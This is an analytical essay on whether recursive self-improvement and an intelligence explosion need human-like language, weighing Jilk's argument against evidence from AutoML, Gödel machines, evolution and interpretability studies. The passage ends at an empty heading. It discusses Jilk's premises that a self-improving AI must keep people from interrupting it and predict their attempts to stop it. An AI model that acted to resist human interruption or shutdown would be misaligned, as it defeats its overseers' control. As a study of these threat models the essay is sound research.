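# Does recursive self-improvement require language? The evidence from current AI systems

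## What is claimed, and what would test it

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves whatever produces AI systems, and the resulting system then makes the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable ones, which could do the same. If this process sustained itself and accelerated without human help, it would be an intelligence explosion. Nobody has seen one, but AI systems already help build AI systems, and how far they get is evidence about what recursive self-improvement needs.

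Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, claimed that an AI can sustain an uncontrolled intelligence explosion only if it has a conceptual-linguistic faculty much like the human one, meaning the ability to form concepts from experience and use words to access, combine and communicate them. He held that no AI of the time had this faculty. His main reason for thinking it necessary was that a machine without it could not draw on what people already know.

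Jilk sets two conditions for every system in the chain. First, the system must aim to build a more intelligent successor (or a better version of itself) and be able to do so without human help. Second, it must be able to keep people from interrupting the work. Experiments on systems that improve AI bear almost entirely on the first condition.

### What there is to improve

Most current AI systems are neural networks, in which numbers pass through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. The network's architecture is how many layers it has, how they connect and what each one computes. The training algorithm sets the weights. It runs examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, a method called gradient descent. The learning rate, which controls how big each shift is, is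 a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training starts.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers of a leading model first collect and filter an immense number of examples from across the internet. They then pre-train the model on that data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with narrower datasets or with rewards for good outputs. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Both stages of training run on kernels, the low-level routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. The harness is the code around the finished model that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions and checks its output.

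Automated processes can change all of these parts, but some much more easily than others. Programs have searched for better architectures and hyperparameters for years, and models now generate some of their own training data. Google's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, notes that AlphaEvolve produced faster matrix-multiplication kernels and simpler circuits for AI chips. The harness is the easiest part to change because it is ordinary text and code that an agent can edit. Hardware is the hardest because a program can propose a circuit, but people and factories still have to make the chip.

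### Three things that go by one name

Consider a small program whose only job is to tune a learning rate. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, built one. The gradient is the list of slopes, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the error rises. At each step of training the program compares the current gradient with the previous one:

new rate = old rate + κ × (current gradient · previous gradient)

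The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, which means the last step was too small, so the rate goes up. When they point in opposite directions, the last step went too far and the rate comes down. The constant κ determines how strongly the tuner adjusts the rate.

Chandra and colleagues tested a learning-rate tuner on a small network that reads handwritten digits. After one pass through the data, the network classified 77.48% of the test images correctly with the learning rate fixed at 0.01, and 88.35% with the tuner adjusting it from the same starting value. The tuner improved its product, the digit reader, but did not itself change.

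The tuner has its own setting, κ, which another tuner can adjust. Chandra and colleagues stacked tuners on tuners. Each added layer cut the result's sensitivity to the starting values a human had picked by roughly a factor of ten, until the benefit levelled off after five or six layers. No stack recovered from a starting value that was far too high. Stacking changes the system that does the improving, as well as the digit reader it improves.

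It still falls short of recursion because each tuner adjusts only the one beneath it, and no gain travels back up. A better learning rate doesn't improve the procedure that tunes κ, and a human still chooses the constant at the top. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as an infinite regress, in which a fixed improver limits what it can produce, and adding an improver of the improver only moves the fixed part up one level. The paper proposes combining the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications into a single program that can edit all of itself. For the tuner, this would mean that its rule could rewrite itself and the new rule would then make the next rewrite. The tuner's ability to improve itself would increase only if the new rule did this better than the old one.

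According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made similar distinctions in 2015. At his lowest level, a system changes its own code, whether or not the change improves it. "Weak" recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns, while the "strong" form improves the system's capacity to improve. The paper places automated architecture search at the weak level, where the stack of tuners also belongs, and says that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

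Two papers define the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" loosely. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it means only that the process of improvement refers back to itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The company Anthropic uses the term more strictly. In its *When AI builds itself*, the term means a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and the company says of its own progress, "We are not there yet." These definitions involve two separate properties, recursion and autonomy. People may still do part of the work in a recursive process, and a process that runs without them may never get better at improving.

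*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) specifies two comparisons to test whether a system has become a better improver. Suppose the tuner could rewrite its rule and had kept a record of what worked on earlier networks. In the first comparison, the tuner writes training procedures for training failures it has never met, once with the record and once without. The procedures written with the record must train better networks from the same start and on the same budget. In the second, the tuner that has the record revises itself, once with access to the record and once with it withheld. The revision made with the record must outperform both the other revision and the unrevised tuner. Passing the first test shows that the system has become a better improver, and passing the second as well shows that it used the gain to improve itself again.

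An improver that never changes can still produce better and better systems. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, AIDE², a program that rewrites an AI research agent. It made a series of accepted improvements to the agent while the improver stayed fixed. The experimenters then put one of the discovered agents in the improver's place and compared it with the original improver, in three runs each from a common starting point. The two ended at scores of about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was the better improver.

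### Three routes to better AI

The evidence comes from three kinds of system, which differ mainly in where the proposed changes come from.

A non-linguistic optimizer proposes changes without using any model trained on human language. Examples include the learning-rate tuner and the usual methods of AutoML, which automates the choice of a model's architecture, training settings or learning algorithm. Some AutoML methods follow gradients, as the tuner does. Others use evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a population of candidates, scores each one and keeps the better ones. To improve a poor learning rate, an evolutionary program would try many rates, or many small formulas for setting the rate, and create new candidates from the best ones.

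Evolutionary search can also take its variations from a language model, as FunSearch and later AlphaEvolve do. Scoring and selection stay much the same, but a model trained on a great deal of code writes the candidates. Such a system could replace the tuner's formula with one that starts gently, speeds up and then slows down. It would need little luck to find that formula, because the model's training text describes such schedules many times.

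A language-model agent has more latitude. It is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run experiments, read the results and decide what to do next. Given the same poor training run, an agent might inspect the logs, conclude that the learning rate was fine but the data contained duplicates, and remove them. The agent can set up a search loop like those in the other two kinds of system, or work without one.

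### What would count as evidence

Jilk claims that the faculty is necessary, so a single intelligence explosion that sustained itself without it would refute the claim. Years of self-improvement by systems built on language models would be much weaker evidence in the claim's favour, because they would fit equally well with the view that language is a convenience. The first aeroplanes all had propellers, although powered flight did not require them. The support also depends on whether language models have the faculty Jilk described, which is a separate question. If language-model systems stalled, that would not refute the claim, because Jilk calls the faculty necessary but "by no means" sufficient. Jilk says a system would also need some drive to create successors, and perhaps a way to handle physical objects.

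If a system without language stops improving, the lack of language may not be the reason. The stack of tuners levelled off after five or six layers, but it was adjusting step sizes for a network with a single hidden layer, on an ordinary processor. There was probably little more to gain from adjusting step sizes. To support Jilk's claim, a failure would have to come from a search with a large computing budget and plenty of room for improvement, and it would have to persist as both grew.

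He also limits what could count as evidence against his claim. He excludes a system that improves only its software, inside the computers people have given it, because it would have no effects on the world and could not extend its own hardware. He also excludes a system that must first work out physics and engineering from scratch, because it would be too slow. He concedes that some "prodigious shortcut" to the necessary knowledge might exist, but replies that people could easily shut down a machine that had used it.

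A program without language that kept rewriting its own learning algorithm, with each version better than the last at finding the next, would show that recursive self-improvement does not require language. It would weaken Jilk's narrower claim about uncontrolled explosions without refuting it, since he also argues that building better software for acting in the world takes an understanding of the world.

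### What can spoil the comparison

No experiment has yet compared the three kinds of system over a long run of self-improvement with everything else held equal. Existing comparisons mix the effect of language with several other effects.

Compute is the most obvious thing to account for when comparing a language model with another optimizer. A language model has already had months of training, while a typical optimizer starts with none. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) treats a trained model as the stored product of earlier work and argues that any comparison must first fix what counts as part of the system. A language model may seem to use little compute per improvement if pre-training is excluded, but an enormous amount if it is included. Under Sunehag's criterion, self-improvement is recursive only if each successor makes a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger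 one with the same resources. Faster progress over time does not establish this, because a company can speed up by spending more.

The year also matters. An architecture search from 2017 and an agent from 2026 differ in their use of language, but the agent also has newer chips, newer software and nearly a decade more know-how behind it.

Another factor is the search space, the set of candidates a search can reach. The tuner can reach only numbers. The program in *Hyperagents* edits Python code, which can in principle express any computation, although in the main experiments the underlying language model, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed. A narrow search space makes success easier but limits how much a system can improve. When a language model beats an optimizer that had a smaller space to search, the larger space may explain the result.

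Human help is harder to see. Chen and colleagues sort systems by whether a person reviews every change, audits the results of an automatic score, or takes no part, and they find that nearly all the work they surveyed falls in the middle group. At Anthropic, people still choose the goals. Even the optimizers that search without language have so far always relied on people with a full command of it to pick the task, lay out the search space and write the scoring rule, which favours Jilk's position.

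The last confound is the evaluator, the test that scores each change and determines whether it is kept. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement is stronger when this signal is more reliable. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable, and a model's opinion of its own work is the least. If a method worked on problems with clean automatic scores, much of its success may be due to those scores. Gains from the surrounding search can also be credited to the model by mistake. LEVI, one system in the survey, could use smaller language models once the search around them was better, so a gain from a language model inside an evolutionary loop does not necessarily come from language.

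## The argument that an intelligence explosion needs language

In the first account of an intelligence explosion, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that the machine would have to handle ordinary language "with great facility", for two reasons. People could then teach it rapidly, and natural languages, or something like them, were quite possibly "an essential ingredient of scientific imagination". The second reason raises the possibility that a machine without language could not do science at all. The passage gets little attention. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the blogger jefftk (2026) reported having seen people cite only the paragraph that introduces the explosion. Jilk turned Good's remark into a strict requirement, and his argument was close to Good's first reason, that people could teach the machine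 rapidly.

### Jilk's premises

Jilk compares an intelligence explosion to a fission bomb. Enough neutrons must strike other nuclei to keep the chain reaction going, and the reaction must get far enough before its own energy blows the material apart. His two conditions for an explosion of intelligence, that it sustain itself and that it resist interruption, correspond to these. The argument then runs as follows:

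1. Each system in the chain must be able to build a more intelligent successor without human help. If it needed help, people could end the process by withholding it.
2. Building successors takes a large part of what humanity knows. Faster chips require quantum mechanics and long practical experience with materials and manufacturing. Better software for acting in the world requires an understanding of the world.
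3. Outside people's heads, this knowledge exists mainly in words and diagrams. Tools and machines embody some of it too, but it is very hard to work out from a device alone what it is for and how its makers built it.
4. Only a system with grounded concepts, meaning concepts tied to experience of the things they refer to, can make use of this store.
5. A system without such concepts would have to rediscover much of human knowledge, which would take far too long for an explosion.
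6. The system must also be able to keep people from stopping the process, so it must predict what they will do.
7. People plan, and deceive, in terms of human concepts. A system without comparable concepts would misjudge them.

Jilk therefore requires every system in the chain to have a conceptual-linguistic faculty. He defines a concept as a word linked in both directions to a store of graded, overlapping impressions from experience. Seeing a bank brings the word "bank" to mind, and the word revives impressions of banks even when none is in view.

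His main illustration is the speed of light. Suppose an AI has all the equations of known physics and a thorough explanation of them. To use the speed of light in a new way, it must know what light is, which requires abstracting from examples such as the sun, lightning and fire. It must recognise the instruments that produce and measure light, along with their parts, under all sorts of conditions. It must also tell a physics text from a poem about light. A programmer could enter the number directly, but the AI would have the same problem with every other concept in the explanation.

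The example is a good argument that giving a machine facts one at a time would not enable it to do physics. It does not show that a machine needs human words to learn about light, since a machine could take its own measurements and record them in its own format. Jilk accepts this, saying he does not claim that the faculty is necessary "to understand and operate in the world", only to use what people have already learned. The first half of his argument therefore depends on how long a machine would take to rediscover that knowledge.

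Jilk supports this with an analogy, not a calculation. Once humans had the necessary mental abilities, they took about 100,000 years to reach the point of building AI. Jilk expects a machine to go faster, but it would not know in advance that it needed semiconductors, and it would have to learn by trial and error how to make tools, refine minerals and so on. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist Hall (2007) expected ten years of hardware progress to make a human-level AI 1,000 times as fast as a person. At that speed, 100,000 years would shrink to a century, but the process would take longer because physical experiments would not speed up as much as thinking.

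### What the argument leaves open

Jilk treats the faculty as a minimum requirement for an intelligence explosion, so a system could still do most of its thinking in some other way. It could consult the faculty as a "mere instrumental module", although he thinks the module would have to stay active throughout. He concedes that a lucky shortcut might exist. He also does not argue that superintelligence itself needs language, because people might build a superintelligence directly, without an explosion.

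His two reasons for setting aside an AI that improves only its software are open to question. The first is that such an AI would have no effects on the world. If that is true, an intelligence explosion in software would be harmless, but it could still happen.

The argument is also less convincing now that software runs so much of the economy. Programs route payments, manage warehouses and balance power grids, and their owners install better versions as they appear. A program can have large effects through these systems without understanding them. Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain more reward, has already been used to cool data centres. They expect future agents to operate telescopes and laboratory robots through digital interfaces.

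The second reason, that such a system could not extend its own hardware, assumes that people would stop supplying more computers, but they are competing to supply them. David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first round of funding. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google will supply the computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. A self-improving program in such a company would not have to obtain its own hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also discusses explosions in technology and industry that would follow one in intelligence,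 so an explosion that began in software would not necessarily be limited to software.

Jilk's best answer is that all this is human cooperation, which people can withdraw. He writes that even if a software-only system had internet access, its effects would go no further unless people helped it or it could manipulate them. This supports his claim about an *uncontrolled* explosion. But systems that use language also depend on people for chips and power, so by the same standard they couldn't cause an uncontrolled explosion either. His answer also gives no reason to think that software needs language to improve itself.

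The half of the argument about control, meaning the ability to resist interruption, rests on theory alone. Jilk reasons that a system relying on statistics of past behaviour would be easy to mislead, and he cites the care the Allies took to hide that they had broken the Enigma cipher. A machine with no grasp of human motives would plausibly lose to people who wanted to stop it, but people might not try to stop a process they saw as useful. Jilk could reply that such a process was still under control, since people could end it when they chose. Either way, this half of the argument concerns who is in charge and has little bearing on what it takes to improve an AI.

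### Evolution, and why programs stall

Natural selection is a counterexample. It produced human intelligence without concepts or words, by blindly varying organisms and keeping the ones that reproduced. It can also improve its own means of improvement. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which Barnett and colleagues (2025) forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA in a regulatory gene. This stretch mutated very easily and worked as a switch that let the bacteria adapt again and again.

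Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues found something similar in self-replicating computer programs (*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, 2024). Some gains in adaptability came from changes in which mutations were likely, which sped up adaptation to environments the programs had met before, while others came from higher mutation rates, which helped in entirely new environments. So a process without language can get better at improving. An explosion would also need each gain in adaptability to speed up the next.

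Jilk can reply that evolution proves his point about time. Life took more than three billion years to get from single cells to people, and people with language then built AI in a tiny fraction of that time. A computer can run through generations much faster than bacteria, but he doubts that learning in a simulation would carry over to the real world, because simulations leave so much out. That doubt is fair for robotics and chemistry but weaker for machine learning, where an experiment consists of training a real network on a computer rather than simulating one.

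Hall also asked why evolution had kept going when every self-improving program had stopped. By 2007 many researchers had concluded from these failures that unlimited self-improvement was a "bootstrap fallacy". The best-known failures were two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which also revised its own rules of thumb. Both did well at first and then stalled, as did genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection.

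Hall blames the growing amount of computation that search requires. If a program can add any of ten components at each step, it has ten candidates with one component, a hundred with two and ten billion with ten. Each success makes the next search larger. A learner can narrow the search with an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some kinds of solution, but a bias strong enough to make learning fast also limits what it can learn. By this reasoning, evolution "should have run out of steam, like AM, with unicellular life". Since it didn't, Hall infers that some technique in evolution keeps reducing the search as organisms grow more complex, and he thinks programmers might adapt it for software.

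A program without language may stall because its search grows too fast, no matter what it knows about the world. This is a rival explanation for the failures we would expect if Jilk's argument were right. Language is one way to shrink the search, because a description of what worked before rules out many bad candidates, but evolution seems to have had another way.

Hall's solution was the scientific community. He argued that any individual can get stuck with the wrong bias, but a community can try many biases and, over a series of upheavals, find ones that fit. He concluded that self-improvement without limit would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and would start more slowly than people feared. To explain this power, Hall mentions a sliver of creativity together with the ability to imitate, but not language. Jilk would ask how a community could pool its results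 without words, which seems to be the better question.

One detail in Hall's paper supports Jilk's argument more directly. Automatic programming had languished since the 1980s, and Hall repeats a colleague's explanation. Lou Steinberg had told him that a machine needs arbitrary knowledge of the real world to understand a short specification of a program. Hall therefore expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". The systems that learned to write programs from ordinary requests were language models, trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

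### Knowledge that designers build in

An optimizer doesn't have to process physics books if people who have read them design its search space. For example, a designer can specify the building blocks of a neural network and leave a program to arrange them. The program then benefits from decades of research without processing any of the text.

Jilk's remark about entering the speed of light by hand applies here. The designer's knowledge covers the problems the designer foresaw, and the program can neither extend that knowledge nor fetch more. A person therefore has to come back and enlarge the search space, which is the human help that Jilk's first premise excludes. This reply is not decisive, because Jilk himself counts humans as the first link in the chain, and help given once at the start is different from help that a process always needs. The reply's force depends on whether the knowledge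 supplied at the start is enough for the process to continue without more help.

Experience suggests that progress in AI often does not depend on building human knowledge into systems. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and found that building in researchers' knowledge helps in the short term, but progress then levels off and a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes the earlier approach. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search and self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later, and speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern.

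The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the winning methods also rely on human ingenuity. For example, he argued that building chips for one particular network structure only changes where people have to apply their intelligence. If he is right, the history of AI contains few clear cases of a machine succeeding without built-in human knowledge, and Jilk's opponents have less evidence for their position.

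### A machine that proves its own improvements

The most complete design for self-improvement without human language is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named after the logician Kurt Gödel. In the design that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets out, the software has one part that acts on the environment and another that searches for proofs. Its designers supply axioms in a formal logic. These describe the hardware, the starting code, the rewards and costs of actions, and whatever the designers assume about the environment. The machine's aim, or utility, is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

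u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each time step, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the average over the ways in which the environment might behave. The searcher generates candidate programs together with attempted proofs. A candidate may rewrite any of the software, including the searcher, but the machine runs it only after proving that

u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

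The right-hand side includes every better candidate the searcher might find later, so a proof shows that the rewrite is worth more than waiting for any of them. The proof also accounts for the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites. This avoids the regress of the stacked learning-rate tuners, where the top one was always fixed.

A working Gödel machine that kept improving would be recursive self-improvement without language, but nobody managed to build one. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) calls the demand for proof impractical and replaces it with experiments on coding agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible version "remained elusive until the advent of powerful LLM agents". This history fits Jilk's view, but the later systems replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests as well as his systematic search with a language model, so their success does not show how much was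 due to language.

Part of the difficulty is that the original searcher is slow. It divides its time among all possible proof-generating programs, giving longer programs smaller shares. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 10²⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the searcher reaches the proof after roughly 10²³ steps, which would take about three million years at a billion steps per second. Only later searches can reuse earlier discoveries. A better starting guess about which programs are worth trying would greatly reduce the time, and the human record contains many such guesses.

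Jilk's best reply is that if the axioms contain a rich description of the world, people with a full command of language wrote it. The machine has to learn about the world from its own inputs if the axioms contain almost no information about it. Schmidhuber allows this, but the machine would then be back to rediscovering things slowly.

Jilk also invokes Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. An AI therefore cannot in general prove that a new version of itself preserves what mattered in the old one. Schmidhuber had already addressed this objection, arguing that the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a machine with a finite life faces a limited number of events and needs proofs only in particular cases. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine saves more time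 than installing the change takes. The theorem also applies equally to systems with and without language, so it does not support the claim that an intelligence explosion needs language.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton take the opposite view from Jilk. They argue that the knowledge AI can extract from human data is approaching its limit in mathematics, coding and science, and that new discoveries are by definition not in the data, so agents will have to learn from the consequences of their own actions. Sutton had already called in *The Bitter Lesson* for agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable results such as exam scores or the strength of a material, because a system whose actions people grade in advance cannot find strategies that the graders fail to appreciate. They also think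 human language is "highly unlikely" to be the best medium for thought, and that a learning system might discover better ones.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It generated a hundred million formal proofs through reinforcement learning, but it started from about 100,000 others that human mathematicians had written, and a proof checker established with certainty whether each attempt was right. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself, found new strategies that changed how people play, but it too worked in a closed world where results could be scored perfectly. Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" from simulation to open-ended reality.

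Jilk anticipated much of this in 2017. He acknowledged that self-generated learning was promising in narrow or fully symbolic domains, but denied that it would extend to the physical world at anything like the same pace. Sutton's later work supports part of that denial. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes the "big world hypothesis" of Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Silver and Sutton note that learning from physical experience takes as long as the experiments do, and that this may put "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

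Superhuman reasoning in a non-human form would not contradict Jilk, as long as the system could still consult human knowledge. Silver and Sutton's agents mostly could, since they talk to users and may run language models internally. Silver and Sutton also warn that agents can inherit human errors. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, they write, might explain physical events by spirits, and only contact with the world moved people beyond such ideas. They are right, but their example also supports the case for language, because those people had language all along and built on what others had told them or written down.

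Sequoia Capital, an investor in Ineffable Intelligence, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company trains its agents with no pre-training and no human data, and that the goal is a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. Jilk calls this approach hopelessly slow. If such a machine worked out a good part of physics within a few years, his premise about rediscovery would be false, even if the machine never improved itself. The result would count against the premise only if the machine learned from the real world, because in a simulator it could recover physics that programmers had already put there.

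### Two readings of the claim

Jilk's thesis has a strong and a weak reading, which match Good's two reasons for giving a machine language. On the strong reading, any sustained self-improvement needs language. Evolution already counts heavily against this, and a single program that sustained self-improvement without language would refute it. On the weak reading, language is necessary only for using human knowledge quickly. A system without it could improve itself, but would have to rediscover what people already know. Jilk commits himself only to the weak reading and to the premise that this rediscovery would take too many resources for an explosion to occur.

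If the strong reading is right, a non-linguistic optimizer with a growing budget should stop improving however much computing power it has and however much room for improvement remains in its search space. If the weak reading is right, it should keep improving, and do best on problems where trials take few resources and little prior knowledge is needed. It should fall furthest behind systems that use language on problems where all or most of the answer is already written down.

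## Whether language models have the faculty the argument requires

Language-model systems already do part of the work of improving AI. This fits Jilk's claim if the models have a conceptual-linguistic faculty. If they lack it, this counts against his argument even without an intelligence explosion, because he argued that only a system with grounded concepts could use what people have written down.

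Jilk suggested how to look for the faculty. He distrusted purely behavioural tests such as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because engineers can build a system to pass them. He wanted researchers to examine the mechanism as well. His description and his proposed questions amount to four requirements:

1. Perceiving a thing activates the word for it, and the word activates what the system has learned from perceiving such things.
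2. These activations come in degrees, overlap, and depend on context.
3. The system can simulate the world mentally to explore what an action would lead to.
4. It can process human language and apply it "successfully and flexibly in actions that affect the physical world".

The faculty doesn't have to work like a brain, as long as it does much the same job. Jilk thought the deep learning of 2017 fell short because its labels did not interact with one another and activation ran only from picture to label. A current language model also computes each word in a single pass from input to output, but that word then becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model's earlier output affects what it computes next.

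### Concepts without a particular language

A single unit in a neural network usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers learn little by inspecting units one at a time. They instead train a second network to re-express the model's activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or smallness. They trace how the features influence one another and the output. They then strengthen or suppress a feature and check whether the output changes as expected from the trace.

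Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

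The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model was therefore using an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

The shared features might have been English features, since English dominates the training text of many models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested this by retraining models on different mixtures of languages. Shared representations formed even without English or any other dominant language.

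These results are good evidence that models have something like concepts, separate from the words of any one language. They cover only simple tasks, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. The results also don't show that the concepts are connected to perception, since a model could learn from text alone that "small" and "petit" play the same role in sentences.

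### Links between words and pictures

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results that come closer to the two-way link Jilk described. The researchers gave models drawings of faces in two text formats: ASCII art, which builds pictures out of typed characters, and SVG, which lists shapes and their coordinates. They first removed every comment that named a part of the face. One internal feature responded to the eyes in both kinds of drawing and to descriptions of eyes in several languages.

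The link also worked from word to picture. The researchers found features that responded to ordinary sentences about smiles or cats, then changed the strength of those features while a model drew a face. Strengthening a cat feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and suppressing a smile feature produced a frown. Features that promote a particular output controlled the drawings better than features that only recognise a thing, so recognition and production seem to rely on partly different features.

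The same experiments give the clearest evidence for the second requirement, that activation is graded and depends on context. The character "@" did not activate the eye feature on its own, but it did once the lines above it formed the top of a head. In a drawing of a dog, moving the mouth lines away from the eyes made the mouth feature respond most strongly to the dog's red collar. At a setting halfway between the smile and the frown, the model drew a straight mouth.

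All these drawings were text, so the models never processed an image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, processes real images. An image encoder turns each picture into 256 units that the model processes alongside the words. Features that combined how a thing looks with what it means appeared only in the higher of the model's 34 layers, so the model combines words and images only after a good deal of separate processing. Visually similar features also clustered together, which suggests that the language part of the model keeps a separate visual space.

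Jilk could still object that a concept must grow out of the system's own perception and movement, whereas a language model learns mostly from records of other people's experience. The best reply is in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025), which argues that a powerful enough network trained to predict text well also learns about the world that produced the text. It cites research in which language models learned perceptual relationships and causal links that many scientists had thought no system could learn from text. If it is right, a model can get much of a concept's content second-hand, though how much is still in dispute.

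### Errors in perception

Current models often perceive poorly, even when they reason well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across the 18 models, visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

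The 73% depends partly on the choice of questions. Images accompanied 58% of them, so visual errors would have been common even if the models had handled pictures and text equally well. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. A Claude model assigned the causes of the errors, although a Gemini model agreed with it in 84% of cases.

Further results strengthen the evidence that the models are weak at vision. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants and counted how often a model answered all four correctly on four tries each. When they raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision families. Reasoning in words probably can't recover a detail that the model never extracted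 from the picture.

The models also differed from people in which questions they found hardest. People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones, while the models did worst on visual questions and best on mathematical ones. This difference matters because Jilk's argument requires a faculty substantially similar to the human one. A system that misjudges a pointer's position would struggle to use the instruments in his speed-of-light example.

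The errors do not show that the models lack the concepts involved. In most question families where one of the 12 best models made any errors, it made them on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A model with no concept of counting would not do that. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that failures on seemingly obvious tasks do not, on their own, show a lack of general intelligence, and that excellent results on one kind of task do not show broad ability.

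Many models share some of the weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs. After the testers added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best score on visual reasoning was still only 50%.

### Simulating what would happen

Jilk argues that a system has to visualise or simulate what a tool does to use it in a new way. Language models do plan ahead in text. When Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme word "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

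Simulating a physical scene is harder. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 tasks that require intuitive reasoning about images and sorted 8,573 failures by cause. Perception accounted for 53% of the failures and abstract reasoning for 5%. In 41%, the model failed to infer something the picture implied but did not show, such as a hidden quantity. These percentages are shares of failures rather than failure rates, but they suggest that models have more trouble with unseen parts of a scene than with logic. Anthropic leaves open how far a model pictures an image internally before drawing it.

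Jilk notes that people can also reason by treating words as objects, without activating much of the experience behind them. Language models seem to be much better at this than at picturing a scene. This kind of reasoning may be enough for improving software, because an agent can run a program to find out what it does. Simulation would matter more in designing a factory or a laboratory instrument, where each real trial takes time and materials.

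### Acting in the physical world

None of these tests required a model to act on physical objects. Kelly and colleagues gave models single questions and no tools, and they warn that one basic mistake can derail a longer task. Their best model answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. At that rate, it would get through 50 steps without a mistake only about a third of the time, if its mistakes were independent and nothing corrected them. This figure only illustrates how errors add up, because most real steps are easier than questions chosen to make models fail, and an agent can check its own work.

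A language model can also affect the world indirectly, by writing instructions for people or code for machines. Jilk accepts that a system might handle objects indirectly. But if people have to carry out every step, as they do when making chips from AlphaEvolve's circuits, the system depends on help that his first condition rules out. A model that ran an automated laboratory through code, and adapted when an experiment went wrong, would be much better evidence.

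### Whether people need language to think

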